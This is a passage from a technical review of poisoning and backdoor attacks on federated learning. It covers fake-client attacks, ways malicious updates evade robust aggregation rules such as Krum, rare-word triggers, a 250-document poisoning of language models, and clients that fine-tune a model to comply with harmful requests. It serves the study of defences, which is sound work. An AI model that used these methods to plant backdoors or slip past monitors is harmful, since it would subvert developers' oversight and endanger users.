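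The results with simple defences are stronger evidence for the argument. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets at the attacker shares the paper treats as realistic. In runs of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients tampering, attacks did not affect accuracy with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, and lowered it by less than five points with clipping. Clipping also takes little computation because it only measures each update's length, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

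Shejwalkar and colleagues treat small groups of organisations separately. A consortium of banks or hospitals may have up to 100 members who all take part in every round, so its size and participation resemble those of the standard MNIST experiment. The researchers argue that members bound by contract are unlikely to tamper with updates, and find that corrupt data from some members' customers did no harm even when updates were combined with a plain mean. Someone designing a system for hospitals could therefore reasonably copy the 100 clients of an MNIST experiment without assuming that 20 of them are malicious.

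### Fake clients

The 0.01% limit assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker may not need to hack any phones, because free software can imitate many Android devices on one computer. These fake clients have no real data, but the server sends them the current model whenever it picks them, and that is enough for an attack:

1. The attacker chooses a model *w*′ that performs badly, such as one with random parameters.
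2. In each round, every fake client that the server picks receives the current shared model *w*.
3. Each one sends λ(*w*′ − *w*), where λ is a large number.

If a parameter is 2 in the shared model and −1 in the bad one, a fake client with λ = 10 sends −30, which is 10 times the difference. The bad model stays the same throughout training, so the fake updates add up from round to round, whereas random noise largely cancels out. With 10% fake clients, the attack lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32% under trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many fake clients were in each round.

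Cao and Gong also object to calling the plain mean robust when attackers are rare. If the server happens to pick one compromised client near the end of training, the model has no time to recover. A measure based on the highest accuracy leaves out this case.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept both positions, but for different systems. They consider an attacker share below 1% appropriate for applications like Gboard and Siri, which have strong protection against fake accounts, and a share above 10% appropriate for applications built on less secure third-party software. They also describe an intermediate attacker who hacks a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to craft updates for many fake clients. Houmansadr also co-wrote the paper that proposed the 0.01% limit, so he is partly refining his own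 position.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as realistic. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack in which malicious clients use only clean, correctly labelled data and do harm by choosing which samples to train on. The paper lists attacker shares of up to 10% as practical for attacks through training data, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues give. What is realistic for a particular system depends on whether its server can tell a real device from an imitation, not on the dataset or the model.

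### The dataset still matters when the population is the same

Population explains only part of the difference between MNIST and harder tasks. Shejwalkar (2023), in *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, used 1,000 clients for both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them against strong untargeted attacks:

| Rule | Malicious share | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | none | 98.8 | 85.4 |
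| Plain mean | 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | none | 98.8 | 84.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 10% | 95.1 | 56.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 20% | 87.6 | 20.5 |
| Multi-Krum | none | 98.8 | 84.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 10% | 98.6 | 58.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 20% | 97.9 | 25.6 |

With the plain mean, accuracy fell to the level of guessing on both datasets, so the MNIST test could show a defence failing. With 20% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum lost less than one point on MNIST but 59 on CIFAR-10. The number of clients and the share of attackers did not cause this gap. The networks and the images both differed, and the comparison doesn't show which of them did.

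### Backdoors need fewer attackers

The argument about production systems concerns untargeted poisoning, but a small share of attackers gives less protection against backdoors. Shejwalkar also planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model trained with 1,000 clients, of which the server drew 25 per round. The attackers wanted the model to label pictures with a striped wall in the background as birds. With 2% of clients malicious, about 60% of rounds contained no attacker, the same as in the worked example with a 1% share and 50 clients per round. The backdoor still worked 82.7% of the time on average over 1,000 rounds, and accuracy on ordinary images was 84.4%.

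The attackers didn't enlarge their updates. As with edge-case triggers, honest training probably did little to correct the wrong label in the rounds between attacks. The test was narrow because it used rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs. In the same experiments, a pattern of pixels added to nine training images never worked without enlarged updates, so the result depends heavily on the trigger.

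### Triggers split among several attackers

Random selection does more harm to attacks that need several malicious clients at once, such as the distributed backdoor attack, which splits the trigger among them. The researchers who introduced this attack assumed that the server would pick the attackers together at regular intervals. Dao and colleagues had the server pick clients at random instead, which helps to explain why the attack did worse in their benchmark than a fixed trigger with the same number of pixels. Its success rate was 37.8% on CIFAR-10, against 58.2% for the fixed trigger, and it almost never succeeded on FEMNIST.

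On CIFAR-10, ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients each round. If the trigger has four pieces, a round needs at least four attackers to include them all, and fewer than 1% of rounds have that many. The model can still learn the pieces in different rounds, but the updates no longer reinforce one another, and training by honest clients can erase one piece before the next arrives.

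Dao and colleagues report that the attack became stronger and lasted longer when they restored the original assumption, so at least part of its weakness comes from how the server picks clients. An MNIST result for this attack with all attackers present in every round is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on any system that samples its clients, even one that also recognises digits.

### Defences that need each client's history

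Sampling is also a problem for defences that rely on a client's earlier updates. FLDetector predicts each update from the client's previous one, and FedRecover estimates updates from stored ones. Khan and colleagues consider both incompatible with large populations of phones, so they did not test them in that setting.

The Stack Overflow numbers support this judgement. In 1,500 rounds, the server makes 75,000 selections from 342,477 users. If it picks them at random, about 80% of users never take part and only about 2% take part more than once. FLDetector would have an earlier update to use for very few users. An attacker with many devices could also use each one only once, and so never build up a suspicious record.

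When the same clients do return every round, storage becomes the obstacle, particularly for FedRecover. The space its stored updates need is

clients per round × rounds × numbers per update × bytes per number

Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB for an MNIST run of 1,000 rounds. With 100 clients, that is 2 MB per update, or half a million numbers of four bytes each. The same formula gives the cost for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each:

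| What each client sends | Size of one update | 100 clients, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 2 MB | 200 GB |
| All 6.7 billion parameters | 13.4 GB | 1.34 petabytes |
| 2.1 million LoRA parameters | 4.2 MB | 420 GB |

Full updates from the language model would take up 6,700 times as much space as those from the MNIST run, while LoRA updates would take up only about twice as much. A consortium of 100 hospitals that fine-tunes a large model with LoRA could therefore store the records FedRecover needs. For an application with hundreds of thousands of phones, LoRA makes each record smaller but doesn't solve the problem of users who take part once and never return.

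## Why backdoors can be harder to detect in larger networks and text models

Krum and several detectors compare whole updates by distance, which adds up the differences across every parameter. In a larger model, the ordinary differences between honest clients' updates therefore add up to a larger distance, and an attacker can hide a larger change among them. Backdoors in text models may be even harder to detect, because the trigger can be a word that honest clients almost never use.

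### How much room distance leaves an attacker

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed that this room grows with the square root of the number of parameters, *d*. A simplified version of the argument needs only Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose that honest clients' values for each parameter vary around their average with a standard deviation of *σ*.

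1. The squared distance from an honest update to the honest average is about *dσ*².
2. Two honest updates scatter independently, so the squared distance between them is about 2*dσ*².
3. An attacker who knows the honest average sends exactly that average, but shifts one parameter by *B*. The squared distance from its update to an honest one is about *dσ*² + *B*².
4. The attacker is no further from the honest clients than they are from each other as long as *B*² is at most *dσ*². The shift can therefore be as large as *σ*√*d*.

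With four parameters, the attacker can shift one of them by two standard deviations. Real models allow much more:

| What each client sends | Parameters | Largest shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 199,210 | 446 |
| LoRA matrices | 2.1 million | 1,450 |
| ResNet-18 | about 11 million | about 3,300 |
| Full language model | 6.7 billion | 82,000 |

These figures come from a worst-case analysis, not an experiment. The analysis assumes that the attacker sees every honest update and can control almost half of the clients. Colluding clients can lower their Krum totals by sending identical updates. The analysis also concerns untargeted poisoning, and an enormous change to one weight may ruin a model without planting a useful backdoor. If honest clients agree closely on most parameters, the total distance between their updates is smaller and the attacker has less room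 to deviate.

Norm clipping doesn't help much here, because the malicious update is about as long as an honest one. A rule that examines each parameter separately would easily catch a value 446 standard deviations from the mean. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims each parameter. Bulyan limits how far an attacker can shift each parameter to the order of 1/√*d*, but it tolerates at most (*n* − 3)/4 malicious clients, or 24 out of 100.

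An attacker can also spread the same distance over the whole update. In the calculation above, moving every parameter by one standard deviation adds *dσ*² to the squared distance, as much as moving a single parameter by *σ*√*d*. "A Little Is Enough" uses such small shifts. Baruch and colleagues argue that the same malicious values get past both trimmed mean and Krum, and therefore Bulyan.

### Relative backdoor strength

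The square-root argument assumes an attacker with unusual knowledge. *Dim-Krum* (Zhang, Su and Sun, 2022) analyses a more ordinary attacker, a client that trains on poisoned data. The client's update contains the same random variation as an honest update, plus a shift caused by the backdoor.

They define relative backdoor strength as |*Δ*|/*σ*, where *Δ* is the average shift that the backdoor causes in a parameter and *σ* is that parameter's standard deviation among honest clients. If the parameter averages 0.10 among honest clients with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the backdoor moves the malicious client's average to 0.12, the strength is 1.

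Suppose the server looks at one parameter and suspects whichever of two clients is further from the honest average. It makes an error when the malicious client happens to be closer. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the probability of an error is

2 × Φ(*Δ*/(√2*σ*)) × Φ(−*Δ*/(√2*σ*))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

| Relative strength | Probability of an error |
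|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.03 |

At strength 0, the server does no better than chance. At strength 1, it does only slightly better, so it has to combine evidence from many parameters to detect such a backdoor.

### Whether more parameters help the attacker or the server

For a set of parameters, the server compares total squared distances from the honest average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of an error is less than

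4 × (sum of *σ*²(*σ*² + *Δ*²)) / (sum of *Δ*²)²

Both sums run over all the parameters that the server compares. If *σ* is 1 everywhere and the backdoor shifts *k* of the *d* parameters by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the upper sum is *d* + *k*, the lower sum is *k*, and the bound is 4(*d* + *k*)/*k*². A bound on a probability is useful only if it is below 1, which here requires *k* to be more than about 2√*d*.

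| What each client sends | Shifted parameters needed | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | about 900 | 0.45% |
| LoRA matrices | about 2,900 | 0.14% |
| Full language model | about 164,000 | 0.0024% |

As a model grows, more parameters must shift for a backdoor to be detected, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Whether a backdoor is harder to detect in a larger model therefore depends on how the number of parameters it shifts grows with model size. A backdoor that always shifts 2,000 parameters exceeds the detection threshold in the MNIST network but is far below it in the language model, so it is harder to detect in the larger model. A backdoor that always shifts 1% of the parameters is easier to detect in the larger model, because it is about twice the threshold in the MNIST network and 400 times the threshold in the language model.

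The bound is loose. Under a normal approximation, the actual error at the threshold with this many parameters is about 16%, much better than guessing. The proof also adds up variances as if the parameters varied independently, but parameters in a real network often move together, which makes the total distance noisier and detection harder than the formula predicts.

The two calculations give very different amounts of room because the attackers differ. In the MNIST network, 900 shifts of one standard deviation each have a combined length of 30 standard deviations, compared with the 446 available to the attacker who knows everything. That attacker gets the extra room by removing the ordinary variation from its own update, which a client that only trains on poisoned text can't do.

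### Measurements on images and text

Zhang and colleagues compared backdoors in images and text by their relative strength and by a distance ratio, which is the malicious client's total distance to its nearest neighbours divided by the same total for the median client. A ratio above 1 means that the malicious update stands out.

On images the ratio was far above 1. On text it was below 1 when they counted every parameter. The malicious update was therefore closer to its neighbours than a typical honest update, so Krum would tend to keep it. When they counted only the parameters the backdoor shifted most, the ratio on text rose above 1, and relative strength rose too.

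The images in this comparison were MNIST digits, so it is a direct case of an MNIST result that did not carry over to text. But the network also changed, from a small LeNet with roughly 60,000 parameters for MNIST to a text model with about 8.5 million, estimated from its published dimensions. The attacks differed too, and one of the three image attacks was label flipping, which need not involve a trigger.

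Selecting the most shifted parameters also raises the measured strength even when the differences are random, because the largest of many random differences will look large. The image backdoors offer a partial check, because their strength changed little under the same selection, but the researchers left out the smallest selections for images because the results were unstable.

The second comparison is of attack success rates when one client in ten was malicious. An earlier study by a different team reported a rate below 75% on images with nearly every defence. Zhang and colleagues write that the rate on text easily exceeded 95% for most attacks and defences, but their table shows it above 95% in only 13 of 32 combinations of four attacks and eight aggregation methods, and above 75% in 22. With the plain mean, three of the four attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time.

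The image figures come from elsewhere, so the two sets of experiments could differ in the attack, the network, the training schedule and the amount of poisoned data. Three of the four text tasks also had only two possible answers. Another reason not to read the gap as a difference in detection is that the image backdoors were weaker to begin with. Their success rate was below 75% even with the plain mean, which detects nothing. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues produced stronger image backdoors by enlarging the malicious update, reaching 99% or 100% on three image sets.

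### Why a rare word can hide a backdoor

A text model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues used a model with 25,000 words and 300 numbers per word, so embeddings make up 7.5 million of its roughly 8.5 million parameters. Their triggers were letter combinations that rarely occur in English text, such as "cf" and "tq".

A client whose text never contains "cf" gets no training signal to change that word's 300 numbers. If nine honest clients send 0 for one of these numbers and the attacker sends 1 in every round, the plain mean moves it by 0.1 per round, or by 3 after 30 rounds. For a common word, honest clients' updates would counteract this shift. The 300 numbers are only 0.0035% of the update, so a change to them adds little to the total distance unless it is large. By the formula above, shifts of strength 1 would have to affect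 about 5,800 parameters of this model before the bound became useful.

Convolutional image networks give a backdoor less of this protection. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so honest clients keep adjusting the weights that a trigger needs. In the fully connected MNIST network, by contrast, the corner pixels are black in almost every digit, and if black is stored as 0, honest clients hardly change the weights attached to them. A backdoor triggered by a white 4 × 4 square in the corner therefore persists like one triggered by a rare word. It is much less well hidden, though, because the square uses 16 × 200 = 3,200 such weights, which is 1.6% of the small network and well above its threshold of about 900.

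The results for different triggers only partly fit this explanation. The table gives average attack success rates over two sets of film reviews, one of Amazon reviews and one of news stories:

| Attack | Trigger | Plain mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | rare word, with changes only to its embedding | 99.4 | 80.7 | 11.5 |
| BadWord | rare word | 99.2 | 87.8 | 64.2 |
| BadSent | the sentence "I watched this 3d movie" | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.5 |
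| HiddenKiller | a particular sentence structure | 78.8 | 60.1 | 41.6 |

EP changes only 300 numbers, so it should be the best hidden of the four, yet Krum stopped it completely. Its success rate was 11.5%, about what one would expect without a backdoor, since the model misclassifies about 13% of ordinary text. The change to those few numbers may have been so large that it dominated the distance Krum measures. The result against the median is more surprising. If nine of ten clients send 0 for these numbers, the median is 0 and the attack should fail, but it succeeded 80.7% of the time. Either the honest clients' text contained the trigger words after all, or more of the network carried the backdoor than the attack's description implies.

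BadSent was the hardest attack to stop, although its trigger is a sentence made mostly of common words. The sentence as a whole is rare, so the backdoor probably depends on how the network combines words rather than on a single word's embedding. Rare words can therefore hide a backdoor in text, but they were not the most effective way to do so in these experiments.

### Counting only the largest differences

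Zhang and colleagues designed a defence, Dim-Krum, around the idea that comparing every parameter buries the backdoor. In each round the server does the following:

1. For each pair of clients, it finds the 0.1% of parameters on which they differ most and averages those differences. This is the distance between the two clients.
2. It adds up each client's distances to its nearest neighbours, as in Krum.
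3. It adds 0.9 times the client's running total from earlier rounds.
4. It averages the client with the lowest total and that client's neighbours.
5. It adds random noise, scaled to the spread of the updates it kept, in every round except the last.

Dim-Krum cut the four attacks' average success rate to 18.4%, compared with 53.7% for Krum and 94.4% for the plain mean. It lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average, and by four on one set of film reviews.

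The best evidence that distance over all parameters hides the attack comes from a test in which only the share of parameters counted in step 1 changed. The attack was BadSent:

| Share of parameters counted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9 |
| 10% | 89.1 |
| 1% | 48.1 |
| 0.1% | 22.2 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 0.001% | 19.8 |

This is a much cleaner experiment than the comparison between images and text because the data, network and attack stayed the same. The defence was useless when it counted all the parameters, even with the noise and the running totals. Counting fewer parameters was not enough by itself, as the attack's success rate was still 64.2% without the noise and 52.9% without the running totals.

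Dim-Krum depends on conditions found in the standard MNIST experiment but not in a phone application. All ten clients take part in every round, so the server can keep running totals for them, and by default their data are identically distributed. With a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.9, which is mild by the standards of other experiments, the backdoor's success rate tripled to 57.3% and accuracy fell to 78.3%, seven points lower than with the plain mean. Greater differences between honest clients increase *σ*, so the same backdoor has a lower relative strength. With four malicious clients out of ten and identically distributed data, the success rate was 53.7%.

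The averages also obscure how much the success rate varied with which client was malicious (a standard deviation of 10 to 20 points). The rate was low when Dim-Krum detected the malicious client and high when it didn't.

The researchers also tried attacks designed to get past Dim-Krum, including one that penalises large changes to the model. None raised the success rate above 18%. They suggest that large changes are easy to detect, while the added noise swamps small ones. But they tested these attacks only with rare-word triggers, which Dim-Krum already handled better than sentence triggers, so the result may not hold for sentences.

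A detector that looks for a few unusual parameters may also reject honest clients with unusual vocabularies, such as doctors or speakers of a minority dialect. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem on CIFAR-10. The attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while ten honest clients had correctly labelled photographs of the same planes. Krum never selected an update from any of those honest clients.

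### Text and images in the same study

Wang and colleagues, who introduced edge-case backdoors, tested the same defences on photographs and tweets. They trained VGG-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and an LSTM on Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled by mood. For the tweets, they relabelled positive posts about one film director as negative. In both experiments, ten clients took part in each round, and one attacker took part every ten rounds.

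In one study, an attacker that only poisoned its data failed against both Krum and Multi-Krum on photographs. On tweets, it still failed against Krum but got past Multi-Krum. When the attacker also kept its model within a carefully tuned distance of the shared one, it got past every defence on both datasets. A client that only poisons its data may therefore be harder to detect in text, but that difference disappears once the attacker also constrains its model in this way.

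Dao and colleagues also attacked two text models in their BackFed benchmark, but published no defence results for them. One was an LSTM that predicts the next word in Reddit comments, and the other was ALBERT, a compact transformer that classified tweets as positive or negative. With the plain mean, the attack success rate on both stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. On Reddit it fell by less than one percentage point over the last 50 of those rounds. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy dropped by more than three points when the attack began, then recovered.

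These rates are much higher than the 58.2% and 65.2% that the fixed trigger achieved on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, but the attackers were also more aggressive:

| | Main image runs | Text runs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of a malicious client's data | 20 of 64 samples per batch | all of it |
| Enlarged updates | no | yes (model replacement) |
| Length of attack | 300 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Clients per round | 10 or 30 | 50 or 100 |
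| Trigger | small patch of pixels | ordinary sentence |

In every run, 10% of clients were malicious. About 35% of the CIFAR-10 rounds, which had ten clients each, contained no attacker, compared with fewer than 1% of the tweet rounds, which had 50 clients each.

Another of the benchmark's image experiments is a better match for the text experiments. When all the attackers enlarged their updates in a single round, the backdoor succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, which removes much of text's apparent advantage. Backdoors can also persist in image models. The ordinary fixed trigger kept working more than half the time for 263 rounds after the attack on CIFAR-10, but for only 48 on FEMNIST. The text triggers were short everyday sentences, so these results can't test the rare-word explanation.

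Model size probably doesn't explain the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, because the two text models have about 11 or 12 million parameters each, similar to the ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 runs.

### Changing only the network

Experiments that change the network but keep the data fixed test the effect of size more directly. Wang and colleagues trained VGG-9 on CIFAR-10 at half, normal and double width. Doubling the width of neighbouring convolutional layers quadruples the number of weights between them, so the widest version had about 16 times as many of these weights as the narrowest. They also trained the LSTM on the tweets with 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers per word, and matched the number of hidden units to this each time.

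On both tasks, the backdoor was easier to plant in the wider networks. Wang and colleagues had expected this because networks with spare capacity can memorise even random labels, and a backdoor is an extra set of labels to memorise. Narrower networks were less accurate on ordinary inputs, so an operator who shrinks the model to protect it gives up some accuracy.

The experiment measures how well the backdoor worked, but not how easily a server could detect the malicious update. A wider network might learn a backdoor with a smaller change, which would make detection harder. Alternatively, the change might be spread over more parameters, which could make detection easier according to the earlier formula. Recording relative strength at each width would distinguish between these possibilities.

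Wang and colleagues' theory gives some support to the idea that a backdoor can need smaller weight changes in a larger network. Suppose altering the input by at most *ε* can already fool the model on *m* chosen examples. They prove that an attacker can then make a permanent backdoor for those examples by changing one layer's weights by at most *ε*√*m*/*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how distinct the layer's responses to different examples are. The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples. Covering all 60,000 MNIST training images would therefore require at least 60,000 units, but the standard network's hidden layers have 200. The theorem is better suited to very wide networks and doesn't strictly apply to the ones in these experiments.

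They also prove that finding backdoors is computationally intractable in the worst case. That result applies to checking a finished model against a perfect labelling rule. It doesn't cover the different task of spotting one odd update among ten, which Krum can sometimes do.

Zhang and colleagues changed the type of network instead of its width. They repeated their text experiments with two recurrent networks, a family that includes the LSTM:

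| Network | Plain mean | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 94.4 | 53.7 | 18.4 |
| Bi-GRU | 96.4 | 61.9 | 22.6 |
| Bi-LSTM | 95.9 | 67.9 | 23.3 |

The attack success rates rose a little, but the order of the three methods stayed the same. Krum again stopped EP on the Bi-GRU network. The Bi-LSTM table gives 53.7% for EP under Krum, but this looks like a copying error because the published average implies about 12%.

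The results suggest that the type of network matters less than the trigger, at least among small text classifiers. Word embeddings make up most of the parameters in all three networks, so the networks are nearly equal in size and the results provide no evidence about the effect of size.

### Poisoned documents and model size in centralised training

Studies of centralised training, where one developer has all the data and no server has to judge clients' updates, use much larger models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger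 and normal text otherwise.

An attacker could poison models of every size tested with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they usually train on more text.

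The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful backdoors raised it by more than 200. They trained 72 models, with three random starts for each combination. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean text, which helps separate the effects of the data and the model.

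The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

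For federated learning, this is evidence that larger models are no harder to backdoor, but it doesn't show whether a server could detect the attempt. Attackers also face a different obstacle. Someone who poisons web pages has to get 250 documents into a training set. A malicious client can write as many poisoned documents as it likes, but its update then has to get past the aggregation rule and still have an effect after being averaged with honest updates.

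The finding affects how to compare experiments of different sizes. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, poisoning 10% of the data is a stronger attack on a large text model than on a small one trained on less data. Souly and colleagues also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that the attack works only after a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned examples each step contains. The federated counterpart would be the number of rounds in which an attacker takes part, so experiments that compare models should report that number as well as the percentage of malicious clients.

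## Testing classical defences on the fine-tuning of large language models

The largest federated models discussed so far had about 12 million parameters, and the evidence on larger models came from centralised training. Since 2024, several teams have tried Krum, the median and similar defences on language models with seven billion parameters or more. The defences stopped some attacks but not others. In one set of experiments, whether several of the defences worked depended on which of two similarly sized language models the researchers used.

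### Federated instruction tuning

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests by training it on pairs of an instruction and a good response. In federated instruction tuning, companies, hospitals or other clients keep their own pairs and usually train with LoRA, which adds two small matrices, *A* and *B*, for each weight matrix. *A* starts with random numbers and *B* with zeros. The change to the weights is the product of the two, so it starts at zero and training begins from the unchanged pretrained model. The clients send only these matrices to the server.

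The clients train the MNIST network from scratch. A pretrained language model can already write fluently, so the clients only adjust its behaviour, which a few hundred examples can change. At LoRA rank 32, the clients train about 16.8 million parameters for a model with 6.7 billion.

A language model's output is free text, so researchers can't score it by counting correct answers out of ten classes, as they do with MNIST. They search the text for set phrases or use another language model to judge it, and the two methods can give different results. Accuracy can also miss the harm altogether, because a model may answer ordinary questions as well as before while also giving instructions for making a weapon. This attack differs from untargeted poisoning because ordinary answers stay good, and from a backdoor because the attacker needs no trigger.

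LoRA also creates a weakness that full-weight training lacks. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server that checks the matrices *A* and *B* separately can miss a harmful change that appears only in their product.

### Clients that train on unsafe answers

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this kind of harm, in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*. Ten clients with 500 examples each fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 100 rounds. Seven trained on ordinary chatbot conversations from either the LMSYS-Chat or WildChat dataset. The other three were malicious and trained only on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. These pairs either came from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, or were written by another language model.

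The researchers then gave the finished model the 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They used MD-Judge, another language model, to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe replies. Residual reweighting, a defence not mentioned earlier, gives less weight to updates that lie far from the general trend.

| | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
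|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| Plain mean, attacked | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Median | 23.9 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4 | 14.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 6.4 |
| Residual reweighting | 23.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |

Ye and colleagues say in their abstract that the attack reduced the safety rate by 70% and that existing defences recovered at most 4 points. The detailed results differ a little. The largest fall was 55 points, so the 70% must be relative, but two of the four combinations had relative falls of more than 80%. The largest recovery in the table was Krum's 5.4 points.

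Even with these corrections, no defence removed more than 12% of the damage in any column, and many of the gains could be chance. With 520 requests, a score of 26% has a margin of error of nearly four points either way. The attack was also hard to notice from the model's ordinary work. On a ten-point helpfulness test, the LMSYS-Chat model scored 4.19 without the attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with it.

The results depend on how the replies are judged, however. In the last column, DnC gained about three points when the researchers used MD-Judge. When they searched the replies for set phrases instead, it gained 15 points, recovering nearly a third of the damage.

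### Why the defences failed

Ye and colleagues argue that the malicious updates look ordinary because the two kinds of training have similar goals. Clients with ordinary conversations and clients with unsafe ones both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, but the unsafe conversations teach it to do so for requests it should refuse. Both therefore push the weights in similar directions. To check this, they compared the updates of six honest and four malicious clients and found no separate clusters. Krum gave zero weight to two of the honest clients.

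The experiment's design may also explain the result, because it gave Krum very little chance to work, whatever the size of the model. The server drew only three of the ten clients per round. Of the possible draws, 29% contain no attacker, 53% contain one, and 18% contain two or three, which leaves the honest clients in the minority. With three updates and one attacker, the number of neighbours in Krum's formula (*n* − *m* − 2) is zero, so Krum has no neighbouring updates to compare.

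In further tests with 50 and 100 clients, again with 30% malicious, Krum and DnC still gained no more than 5.8 points. But a larger pool of clients helps these defences only if the server also draws more clients in each round.

The comparison of ten updates avoids the problem of small draws, but the updates come from round 100, the last round. By then the learning rate had fallen close to its minimum, and the model had presumably already learned to comply with harmful requests. Updates from earlier rounds might have been easier to tell apart.

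### Repairing the model after training

In the remedy that Ye and colleagues propose, the server fine-tunes the averaged model after the last round instead of examining the clients' updates. It uses 1,000 new examples, which pair harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset or generate them with another language model or the damaged model itself.

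| Source of the repair examples | Safe replies, average of the four combinations |
|---|---|
| No repair | 13.9 |
| Existing dataset | 27.3 |
| The damaged model | 66.3 |
| Another language model | 80.5 |

With examples from another model, the repair added 58 to 72 points, although the abstract gives a maximum of 69. The repaired models were safer than unattacked models, which averaged 54.7, so the repair did more than undo the damage. Ordinary chatbot conversations contain little safety training, and the 1,000 examples supplied it. The same repair raised an unattacked WildChat model's share of safe replies from 43% to 75%.

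The repair takes 500 training steps, about a sixth of the clients' combined total (100 rounds, three clients, ten steps each). Helpfulness fell by up to 0.3 points out of ten when the examples came from another model, and by up to 0.4 when they came from the damaged model itself.

The design favours the repair in one respect, because the generated attack and repair data used the same harmful questions, and a real server wouldn't know the attacker's questions. This probably made little difference, since the repair worked about as well against BeaverTails, whose questions came from elsewhere.

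A server can plan this repair because it knows what kind of request the model should refuse. If a backdoor has a secret trigger, the server doesn't know which inputs to correct, and these experiments do not show that the repair would remove the backdoor.

### Krum and FreqFed against a hidden trigger

Krum did much better against hidden triggers. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied clients that were all honest but had unknowingly collected poisoned data, for example from a public dataset. Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions. The triggers were rare letter combinations such as "cf" or the everyday word "Firstly".

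When 10% of the training data contained a trigger, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, with little difference between the rare triggers and the everyday word. Poisoning just 2% of the data, spread evenly over all the clients, was enough for a success rate above 70%. The attack was weaker when fewer clients held the poisoned data. When one client in ten had 10% of its data poisoned, the success rate stayed below 1%. With four such clients it rose above 60%, which was no better than the evenly spread attack, although about 4% of all the data carried a trigger, twice as much as before.

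The researchers then tried Krum, FreqFed and FoundationFL as defences. FreqFed breaks each update into slow and fast variations, as audio software does with sound, and clusters the clients by the result. FoundationFL adds artificial updates to the real ones before taking a robust average such as the median.

Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed beyond that point. They lowered ordinary accuracy by one or two points. With FoundationFL, the success rate rose even when fewer than half of the clients were affected. The results for one affected client in ten are uninformative because of the ceiling problem, as the attack failed there even without a defence. At four in ten, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time without a defence, so the near-zero rates with Krum and FreqFed show that they were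 effective.

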